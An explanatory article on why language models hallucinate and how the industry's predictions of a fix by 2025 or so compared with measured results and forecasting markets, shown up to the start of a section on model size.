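# Predictions that language models would stop hallucinating, and other overpredicted fixes

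## What hallucination is and how a language model comes to produce it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, using patterns from a very large collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. What they write is fluent and often right, but some of it is false, and the wording gives no sign of which part. For example, a chatbot asked for an obscure scholar's birthday will often give an exact day and month that are wrong. This is usually called hallucination. From 2023 on, developers, investors and commentators predicted that it would disappear within a year or two.

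Whether such a prediction came true depends on what counts as a hallucination and how rare hallucinations have to become. Neither question has an agreed answer, and why models hallucinate is relevant to both.

### How a model learns to write

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word throughout a huge body of text. At each point, the program gives every possible next word a probability, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole passage, so a base model in effect assigns a probability to every possible text. It produces new text by drawing one word at a time according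 to these probabilities.

Training text does not label statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains for a general audience. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the problem with a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well. But a program that makes up whole sentences of this sort will almost always produce falsehoods, even though each one looks just like the true sentences in its training text.

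A base model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. In human feedback training, people rate sample answers, and the ratings steer the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many products also use retrieval, which gives the model web pages or documents relevant to the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits human feedback training with reducing hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But people tend to reward friendly, affirming answers, which can leave a model overconfident and too ready to agree, according to a January 2026 explainer for students from Duke University Libraries.

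### Three different failures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. This definition covers at least two kinds of failure, and people often use the term for a third.

The most familiar kind of hallucination is a false claim about the world. In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. One answer placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007, but Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

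A model can also make a claim that the document it was given does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article said the regulator approved it in 2019. The summary is judged only against the document, so adding a true detail that the article never mentions counts as an error, while repeating the article's mistake does not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that some researchers prefer to reserve the word "hallucination" for this failure and call false claims about the world a problem of factuality, because judging factuality takes an outside authority, whereas anyone can compare a summary with its source. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict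 a supplied document, since a check against the source could filter out such errors.

Language models also make slips in reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The word was in the question, so the model wasn't missing any facts. It erred partly because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues count such slips as hallucinations because they contradict the prompt, though an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala notes that many people class them as reasoning or arithmetic errors. The separate category is more useful here, because a remedy that helps with letter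 counting may not help when a model doesn't know someone's birthday.

A narrower definition has also gained some ground. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes counting only confident errors, so a wrong answer that begins with an honest "I'm not sure, but" would no longer be a hallucination. This has some merit because readers can act on a warning, but it also means a developer could reduce hallucinations without making any answer more accurate.

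### Why writing valid text is at least as hard as judging it

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang published the most influential explanation of why language models make false claims about the world. Vempala worked at Georgia Tech and the other three at OpenAI. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. Their argument relates writing text to the easier task of judging it, then shows that for some facts even judging is hopeless.

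Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now mix a test pile, half of it real training text and half of it errors picked at random, and ask for a verdict on each item: valid or not? Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it already assigns each text a probability. Call a text valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then reads:

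share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − (calibration gap)

The result follows from counting the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge passes an error only when the model gives it a probability above the cutoff, which means the model tends to write it. If the judge passes a tenth of all possible errors, those errors must make up more than a tenth of the model's output. The judge rejects a valid text when the model gives that text too little probability. A model whose probabilities match its training text overall still puts the right total amount of probability below the cutoff. But valid texts are few, and each can account for only a little of that total, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test pile.

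Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, in which the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff equals the share of training text that does. The calibration gap is the difference between these shares. Pretraining pushes it towards zero, because if the shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to find that improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, at least for multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and later training made it less so.

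Two trivial models avoid the errors the theorem predicts. One answers "I don't know" to everything, and the other recites its training text word for word, which produces no errors if the text has none. Both are bad at predicting new text, which is the ability pretraining optimizes. In a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) summarized the result roughly as saying that a base model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will produce invalid ones.

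### Facts that appear only once

The judging is hard when a fact follows no rule and appears rarely or never in the training text. Spelling follows rules, which a model can learn from enough examples. Country capitals follow no rule, but each appears in the training text many times. OpenAI compares learning birthdays to sorting pet photos by the animal's date of birth, which no algorithm could learn to do, however advanced, because the photos don't show it. For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, a model can do no better than a 1-in-365 guess.

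Nobody can count what is missing from the training text, but we can estimate how often such a person will come up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that are of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be of something new. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. If she had seen every species in the log dozens of times, a new one would be unlikely.

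Kalai and colleagues apply this to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text at all. A calibrated base model will still state birthdays for such people at about that rate, and 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong, which gives an error rate of 19.9%. The exact theorem subtracts safety margins of about 2 percentage points at this size, so the guaranteed minimum is 18%. With only a million statements, the margins grow to about 12 points and the minimum drops below 8%, so the rule of thumb holds only for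 large collections.

The model may well reproduce many of the once-seen facts correctly. Its errors fall mainly on facts it never saw, and the once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many of those there are.

The result rests on several assumptions, some harmless and some not:

- The training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains plenty, which should only push the error rate up.
- Each fact has a single wording, and questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this fails.
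- Wrong versions of a fact far outnumber right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for every birthday.
- No pattern connects the facts, so the known birthdays give no hint about the unknown ones.
- The model is calibrated in the weak sense above.

The no-pattern assumption limits the theorem's reach the most. In science, for example, known results make some untested claims far more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original assumptions in the earlier Kalai and Vempala paper would make discovery by a language model practically impossible, which seems too strong. The 2026 paper relaxes the no-pattern assumption and finds that discoveries and hallucinations come from the same pool of unseen statements. Where candidates have an even chance of being true, a model should produce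 about one hallucination per discovery. The Kalai-Vempala framework also defines a fact oddly, as whatever the source of the training text can produce (*Innovation*, 2026). A model with Wikipedia as its only source would therefore be hallucinating whenever it made a statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

The theorem also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations, such as the invented cases in legal research that led a court to fine lawyers $5,000. The titles of published works usually appear in many places, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the theorem's minimum hallucination rate for such facts is close to zero. They suggest that invented references have other causes, such as limited capacity in the model.

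Experiments support the direction of the effect, though not its exact size. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the models also became less calibrated and the theorem subtracts for that. Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

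This floor on the hallucination rate applies to base models that predict text well, and later training can break the calibration it depends on. Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Vempala told his audience that later training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. It has not done so in practice, and Kalai and colleagues say this is partly because most tests score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know."

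### Two ways of counting

Two measures are called the "hallucination rate", and they can give very different numbers for the same model. One is the wrong-answer rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the other in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), its 6,000-question test of factual recall without web access. This measure divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes those it answered partly correctly and those where it abstained by answering that it did not know.

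Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstains on 300. Its wrong-answer rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Its hallucination rate in the Artificial Analysis sense is 100 out of the 400 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 25%. The developer then releases a successor that knows more.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer rate | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) |
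|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 100 | 300 | 10% | 25% |
| Successor | 800 | 80 | 120 | 8% | 40% |

The successor gives fewer false answers than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate is more than 50% higher. Both results are correct because the wrong-answer rate measures how often a user can expect a false answer, while the Artificial Analysis rate measures what the model does when it lacks the answer. Someone who wants to announce progress, or the lack of it, can often choose the rate that supports their claim.

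Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it did not get right. It answered 39% of all questions correctly and 39% incorrectly. Other tests use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions answered incorrectly. By that measure, *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports rates of 30.0% for a small model from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B) and 58.7% for one from Google (Gemma-2-9B). Both models answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, and the gap arose because the Meta model abstained more often. Under the Artificial Analysis formula used for Grok 4, their rates would be about 49% and 96%.

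### What "fixed" can mean

Someone who predicts that hallucinations will be fixed may mean that they will become much rarer than before, become rarer than human experts' errors, become too rare to matter in use, or stop entirely. Once a model writes something longer than a single answer, it can meet some of these standards but not others.

If a report makes 100 factual claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that every claim is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63%.

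| Accuracy per claim | Average errors per report | Chance of at least one error in 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 98% | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Suppose, using invented figures, that last year's model was right on 95% of claims, this year's is right on 99%, and human specialists are right on 98%. This year's model makes a fifth as many errors as last year's and half as many as the specialists, so anyone who predicted either result was right. But a report of 100 claims would still contain at least one error nearly two times in three, and a reader who needs an error-free report would have to check every claim, because nothing shows where the errors are. Getting down to one flawed report in a hundred would take 99.99% accuracy per claim, a further hundredfold cut in errors.

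The 63% chance of a flawed report at 99% accuracy assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster, since an invented person tends to come with an invented employer and an invented date. Clustering leaves the average number of errors per report unchanged but concentrates them in fewer reports, so the true chance would be lower than 63%, by an amount that depends on how strongly the errors cluster.

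How rare hallucinations must be depends on the use. The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A brainstorming aid may count as fixed if 95% of its answers are free of hallucinations, but even 99.9% may be too low for a tool that drafts court filings.

Never hallucinating is a different sort of goal, because a model can reach it today by refusing to answer. How many correct answers it must withhold depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee that it can. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a more realistic well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers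 wrong. Its confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, which is within the usual range for factual questions. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, this model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it ranked the right answer higher 85% of the time, the top of the range they found in the literature, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

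## Who predicted a fix, by when, and what happened

Almost nobody who predicted a fix for hallucination said how rare it would have to become to count as fixed. Most of the predictions are a sentence or two long, and some were made only because somebody pressed for a date. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt ...*, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his prediction in New Delhi in answer to a professor's question. Raza Habib, co-founder of the London startup Humanloop, gave a date on a conference panel that Fortune organized and covered. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft AI, posted his prediction on X. Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, quotes the post and the argument it started, and adds his own prediction.

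Suleyman later made two more forecasts. He said on a podcast that reliable AI actions would need GPT-6, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI actions*, and he set out his expectations for 2025 in *Agents of action*. Jensen Huang, who runs the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, said at a Hong Kong university that solving hallucination was several years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. He later claimed on CNBC that AI no longer hallucinates, which The Decoder disputes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. The shortest deadline comes secondhand from the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) recalls a 2023 exchange with Reid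 Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn.

| Who and when | Words | Deadline | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, 2023, as Marcus recalls | Hallucinations "would go away in three months" | Within months | None recorded | Wrong, if he said it |
| Sam Altman, June 2023 | "a much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | None, though he said models must learn when users want accuracy | Better, though probably by less than five times |
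| Sam Altman, same answer | "we won't still talk about these" | Same | Same | Wrong |
| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | "largely eliminated by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 | None quoted | Wrong in the ordinary sense of the words |
| Gordon Crovitz, for 2024 | Models will "begin to stop confabulating" | End of 2024 | Paying customers insist on trustworthy output | Too weak to fail |
| Raza Habib, April 2024 | "Within a year" | April 2025 | Base models are already well calibrated | Wrong |
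| Mustafa Suleyman, 2024 (paraphrase) | Consistent results need two more model generations | About 2026 | Up to 100 times more computing power | No agreed test; unreliable in December 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, November 2024 | "several years away" | No exact date | More computation | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman, for 2025 | "we won't be fussing about them as much" | End of 2025 | Many small gains, including better retrieval | Doubtful; nobody measures fuss |
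| Jensen Huang, February 2026 | "no longer hallucinating" | Already true | None quoted | Wrong as stated |

Reporters quote bold predictions more often than dull ones, so this table probably makes the industry look more confident than it was. Almost everyone in the table also had something to sell. For example, Crovitz's company, NewsGuard, licenses ratings of news sources to AI developers, and he named such data as part of the fix.

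### Altman's two claims

The professor who questioned Altman, Ganesh Bagler, builds programs that invent South Asian recipes. He told Altman that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. Altman replied with two predictions, one of which proved more accurate than the other. He said that the problem would be much less serious in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then.

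Whether things got much better by June 2025 depends on how much improvement "much, much better" requires. Two questions that opened in the month Altman spoke give a rough answer. Both were on Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers on their forecasts. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (2023) resolved to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the site's referees accepted that a significant improvement had arrived well within Altman's two years. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) set a harder test. By 30 June 2025, when those two years ran out, OpenAI had to cut hallucinations to a fifth of GPT-4's level at release. The question resolved No.

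OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, came out that August, a little after the window closed. Kalai and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that it had significantly fewer hallucinations than earlier models. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but it also suggests improvement. Altman was roughly right that hallucinations would decrease, and perhaps somewhat optimistic about how much.

The prediction that people would stop talking about hallucinations was wrong. Almost exactly two years after Altman's answer, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (4 June 2025) reported that high-profile errors kept embarrassing users and that doubts about reliability were still holding back adoption. Three months later, OpenAI called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

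One claim could come true while the other fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors per answer fall by two-thirds while people ask five times as many questions. The total number of false answers then rises by two-thirds, and so does the number of embarrassing stories. People also move on to riskier uses as a tool improves, and an error rate that was acceptable in birthday poems can cause a scandal in court filings. Whether people still complain therefore depends partly on how they use the models, which Altman's answer didn't address.

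Altman may not have meant anything close to perfection. He told the same audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth", and the crowd laughed.

### Suleyman's revisions

Suleyman made a bolder prediction in a 2023 post, writing that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Others challenged him almost at once. Crovitz recounts that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and that Marcus said he had already offered $25,000 and heard nothing back. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded a search engine, asked which research papers supported the claim.

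Marcus then reported that, under Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated", a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. This is Marcus's account, and he was trying to win an argument. If it is accurate, the prediction was much weaker than it sounded, because a report with 100 factual claims could still contain about 20 false ones.

Whether the prediction came true by the 20% standard also depends on the questions. On easy enough questions, a model from 2023 could already get fewer than 20% wrong before the prediction was made. On Artificial Analysis's much harder test, Grok 4 still got 39% wrong in 2025, after the prediction's deadline.

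In 2024 Suleyman told the investor Seth Rosenberg that models were not yet consistent enough to act on a user's behalf. According to The Decoder's summary of the conversation, he said models were 80% accurate and needed to reach 99% for users to keep trusting them. He said this would take up to 100 times more computing power, which he associated with GPT-6, and perhaps another two years.

Marcus says Suleyman had accepted the same figure, 80%, a year earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier exchange was about false statements and the later one was about actions, where a model's output has to match a software command precisely. But it suggests that a model could meet the old standard and still be unfit for the products Suleyman wanted to build.

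He needed 99% because errors compound over the steps of a task. If booking a trip takes ten steps and errors at each step are independent, 80% accuracy per step means the whole booking succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Going from 80% to 99% means cutting the error rate from 20% to 1%, a twentyfold reduction.

Suleyman thought some fields could tolerate inaccuracy in the meantime. One of his examples was legal research, since legal questions often have several reasonable answers, but lawyers had already been fined over invented court cases.

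Suleyman's forecast for 2025 was milder again. He expected "enormous progress" but no longer thought that hallucinations would disappear entirely. He called them a critical blocker for widespread adoption, effectively conceding that they had not been largely eliminated by the start of 2025. He predicted that people would fuss about them less within a year, and that an AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine on most topics.

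The search-engine comparison is the most concrete part of this forecast, but it is still hard to grade. A search engine returns a list of pages for the reader to judge, while a chatbot states an answer. Suleyman didn't say whether to compare the chatbot's answer with the top result, the best result on the page, or what a typical person concludes after reading a few of them.

The evidence on his forecast about actions is better. In December 2025, roughly a year and a half after the podcast, Bloomberg (2025) asked him about Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that clicks through websites and makes purchases for the user. He said that it was magical when it worked but "doesn't always get it right," and that Microsoft had not yet made it generally available.

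Across these statements, his goal shrank from nearly eliminating hallucinations to making them less of a concern, while his deadline stayed one to two years away. He may have lowered the goal because he had learned more, and his later forecasts are easier to defend than the first. The deadline is harder to excuse, because someone whose two-year forecast had been too optimistic should probably have allowed more time for the next one.

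### From "within a year" to "no longer"

Habib's prediction is the easiest to grade because he gave a short answer to a direct question. He argued that base models' confidence already matches how likely they are to be right, so developers only had to preserve that match through human feedback training. That made the fix sound like recovering a lost ability, which is usually faster than inventing a new one. The year he allowed ended in April 2025, and less than two months later Axios still described hallucination as an unsolved problem.

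Habib also told the panel that language models could be useful even if they still hallucinated. Google search had always returned links instead of answers, he said, and newer AI search products supplied citations, so people could check what they read. He thought some hallucination was desirable, because a model that helps create new knowledge has to propose things that might be false. This view does not depend on his one-year forecast, and if it is right, the forecast could fail without much harm to his business or anyone else's.

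In November 2024, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang thought models were still several years from giving answers that users could "largely trust." He said people still had to judge for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated, even with developers spending computing power on pretraining, later training that includes human feedback, and "thinking" before each answer. Tom's Hardware reports that he advised developers to keep increasing computation in the meantime, which would benefit Nvidia because it sells the chips they use.

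If "several" means at least three, this forecast cannot fail before late 2027. Its standard is also moderate, since people largely trust many sources that are sometimes wrong, such as doctors and encyclopedias. It has held up best so far among the dated or loosely dated forecasts by industry leaders, mainly because its deadline has not passed.

Fifteen months later, Huang said on CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating", which would mean the fix had come sooner than he forecast. The Decoder calls the statement false, but says he may have meant "significantly less" or "rarely enough" to go unnoticed. It adds that the interview followed a fall in the share prices of Meta, Amazon and Google, all large Nvidia customers, after they announced more spending on AI infrastructure.

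The article's argument against him is mostly indirect. It says that if models no longer hallucinated, firms could automate legal advice and ship AI-written code without human review, but they don't. This is some evidence, but firms might keep human reviewers for other reasons, such as liability or habit. The article also says OpenAI has admitted that hallucinations will likely never go away. This is an overstatement, because OpenAI's researchers limit that claim to base models.

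Still, the tests published in the months before the interview contain thousands of counterexamples to the literal claim that models "no longer" hallucinate. A more charitable reading is that hallucinations had become too rare to matter in ordinary use, but whether that is true depends on the use.

### People who gave no date

Many people were more careful in 2023, including several in the same article as Altman. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that models predict the next word and so would get things wrong at some rate. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was optimistic that developers could teach models to tell fact from fiction "over time", and cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising work.

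None of these statements has turned out to be wrong, but they were hard to prove wrong. Amodei's would be true at an error rate of one in a million. Gates's can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time for it to come true. Bender's is easier to refute because she ruled out a fix altogether, so a model that never hallucinated in normal use would prove her wrong. But she allowed that developers might tune models to be right more often, so even a large improvement would not count against her. She also predicted that readers would find the remaining errors harder to notice, because they would concern more obscure matters.

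The most accurate prediction may have come from Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, which sells a writing tool to marketing firms. He doubted that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving. He regarded hallucinations as a bonus because his customers liked the unexpected ideas.

Marcus was the only sceptic who made a prediction that people could check. In September 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), he predicted that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate, and he expected the same of GPT-6. He was right about GPT-5, which OpenAI says still hallucinates. But his reasoning was about a model that was "just a bigger version trained on more data", which does not fully describe GPT-5, so its errors confirm his forecast more clearly than his reasoning.

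Marcus also says that he offered Hoffman a $100,000 bet on the three-month claim and that Hoffman declined. The refusal is weak evidence of what Hoffman believed. A busy executive may not want the publicity or the trouble of writing terms, and "hallucinations will go away" would have been hard to define precisely enough for a bet. But Marcus offered to bet twice, and there is no sign that anyone accepted.

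### The Metaculus forecasts

Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus were about as optimistic as the executives, though they gain nothing from talking up a product and lose points when they are wrong. Commercial interest is an obvious explanation for the executives' optimism, but it explains the forecasters' optimism less well.

The Metaculus question about a fivefold cut opened on 12 June 2023 and closed on 30 June 2025, close to the latest date in Altman's prediction. In December 2024, the group forecast was an 80% chance of Yes, based on 47 forecasters. The middle half of individual forecasts ranged from 65% to 80%. By the end, 65 people had taken part and the group forecast had dropped to 10%.

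Squared error is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast that OpenAI would manage a fivefold cut | Squared error after a No |
|---|---|
| 80% (December 2024) | 0.64 |
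| 50% (pure ignorance) | 0.25 |
| 10% (final) | 0.01 |

The final 0.01 means very little, even though it looks excellent, because anyone paying attention lowers their estimate as a deadline approaches and nothing has happened. By mid-June 2025, a forecaster mainly had to know whether OpenAI had released such a product yet. The December figure is more informative because a new model could still have arrived in time, and most forecasters expected one that would be good enough.

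We can also estimate how long the optimism lasted. Metaculus gives each group forecast a "baseline score", which averages the following quantity over the life of the question:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the group gave to what actually happened. A forecast that stays at 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and confidence in the wrong answer scores below 0. Metaculus reports a score of −85.7 for the fivefold question. Solving for p gives 2^(−1.857), or about 0.28. So the group did as badly as someone who forecast about a 72% chance of Yes on the first day and never changed it.

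A group that forecast 80% until January 2025, about 79% of the way through the period, and 10% from then on would get the same score. The real forecast surely changed more gradually, but the score makes it unlikely that the crowd grew doubtful early on. Its December figure was typical of its forecasts for much of the time the question was open.

The 47 forecasters were a small group, and some may have entered a number in 2023 and forgotten to update it, which would make the December figure partly out of date. But Metaculus reports that the group forecast scored better than its participants typically did on their own, so using their individual forecasts instead would not generally have helped.

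Forecasters on the same site, though perhaps not the same people, were too pessimistic about a moderate improvement, even though the site's forecasts for a large one were too optimistic. Their median date for OpenAI significantly improving on GPT-4's factual accuracy was 16 November 2024, and they gave only a one-in-four chance of it happening before 7 July 2024. The question officially resolved to 13 May, six months before the median date.

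The gap between the two standards is less certain. One web address for the companion question, by dschwarz and will_aldred, describes the event as "2x less" hallucination, and another refers to 80% accuracy. If both describe the same standard, GPT-4 must have started at about 60% accuracy, since halving a 40% error rate leaves 20%. A fivefold cut from there would leave 8% errors, or 92% accuracy. This reconstruction relies on two web addresses, and the fivefold question may have used a different test, but it is plausible that models passed 80% sooner than people expected and then failed to reach 92% by the deadline.

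This pattern would mislead anyone who extrapolated from early success. A forecaster who saw errors halve six months early in 2024 had a decent reason to raise their estimate for the fivefold cut. But going from a half to a fifth of the original number requires removing 60% of the remaining errors, which are likely to be the harder ones.

### The Manifold markets

On Manifold, people trade shares in predictions for play money, and the price of a share serves as the group's probability. A user called SneakySly created the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, quoting Bender's statement that the problem wasn't fixable and asking whether she would turn out to be right. SneakySly would decide the outcome personally.

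The Manifold market had about 700 participants, many more than the Metaculus question, and its traders were doubtful. An early trade moved the price from 33% to 31%. The price was down to 14% in February 2025 and 5% in May, then rose to 8% in November. With about two weeks left, it was 10%.

This does not contradict the 80% on Metaculus, since "fixed" is a far higher standard than "five times less". The traders took a long time to establish how much higher. SneakySly first said the answer would be No if a copied prompt could still produce a hallucination. A trader called AdamK objected that experts would be able to trick models long after ordinary users had stopped seeing errors, and proposed counting a 99% reduction from GPT-4 as a fix. SneakySly agreed, but in the same comment suggested that a reduction of 95% or more might be enough, which would allow five times as many errors as AdamK's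 threshold.

Another trader asked about abstention, comparing a model that answers 99% of questions correctly and 1% wrongly with one that is right on 80%, wrong on 0.1%, and says it doesn't know for the rest. He preferred the second, which makes a tenth as many false statements. Someone replied that 80% was too low to be useful. SneakySly thought accurate warnings could count as a solution, but hedging every statement could not.

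Because the rules were so loose, traders had to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology's progress. A trader called jonsimon asked SneakySly how serious hallucinations were in GPT-4, and SneakySly answered "medium-small". Jonsimon promptly switched his bet to Yes on the market's successor, explaining that there would probably be enough progress by then to satisfy this particular judge. Since traders were betting partly on the judge, we can't infer from the price what they thought about hallucination itself.

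Manifold's successor market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, extends the deadline by three years. The probability of Yes was 58% in November 2024 and about 50% through the spring of 2025. In May 2025, SneakySly ruled that the whole product would count, including web search, databases and citations, so a chatbot that looked everything up could qualify even if the underlying model still made things up. This ruling should have made Yes more likely, but the probability was down to 40% by February 2026.

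Part of this decline is expected, because every month without a fix leaves less time for one. But a drop of 18 points in 15 months is large when the deadline was still almost three years away. Although Huang announced during this period that a fix had arrived, traders seem to have become less confident that one was coming.

Some users have tried to write questions that need no judge. AdamK suggested counting a model as fixed if it attempts more than half of the questions on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and gets no more than about 3% wrong. A Manifold question on whether OpenAI would release a frontier model before 2027 with at least five abstentions for every wrong answer on that test stood at 63% in March 2026. It had only five traders, so that figure is weak evidence. The question is still far better than the popular ones, because anyone with the test results could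 settle it and a model that declined to answer anything on the test would not qualify.

In a different market, Manifold traders bet on how developers would solve hallucination for the vast majority of applications by 2028. In May 2025 they gave 53% to "It won't be", 15% to access to the internet and to databases of scientific papers, and 9% to bigger models with more data and reinforcement learning, the approach many developers had been counting on in 2023.

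## The first expected fix: larger models and human feedback

In early 2023, many developers hoped to cure hallucination by building even larger models and training them more on human ratings. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the most optimistic. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, held shortly before GPT-4's release, the journalist Craig Smith complained that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever answered that there was "quite a high chance" that human feedback training would "address hallucinations completely".

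Sutskever expected this because, he claimed, pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality", so people only had to teach them which outputs were acceptable. He admitted that he didn't know whether the model would really learn, and said "let's find out". He gave no deadline, though he doubted that the limitations of the time would remain two years later.

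His claim about knowledge was too strong, since some facts, such as some people's birthdays, never appear in the training text. When a fact is missing, human feedback has to teach the model not to guess, which is a different task from teaching it to prefer true answers over false ones. Most of the encouraging early evidence was about teaching models to prefer true answers.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

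A model's size is the number of adjustable values inside it, called parameters. More parameters give a model more room to store facts, so it was natural to expect larger models to make fewer false statements. But *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) identified a kind of error that should get worse with size.

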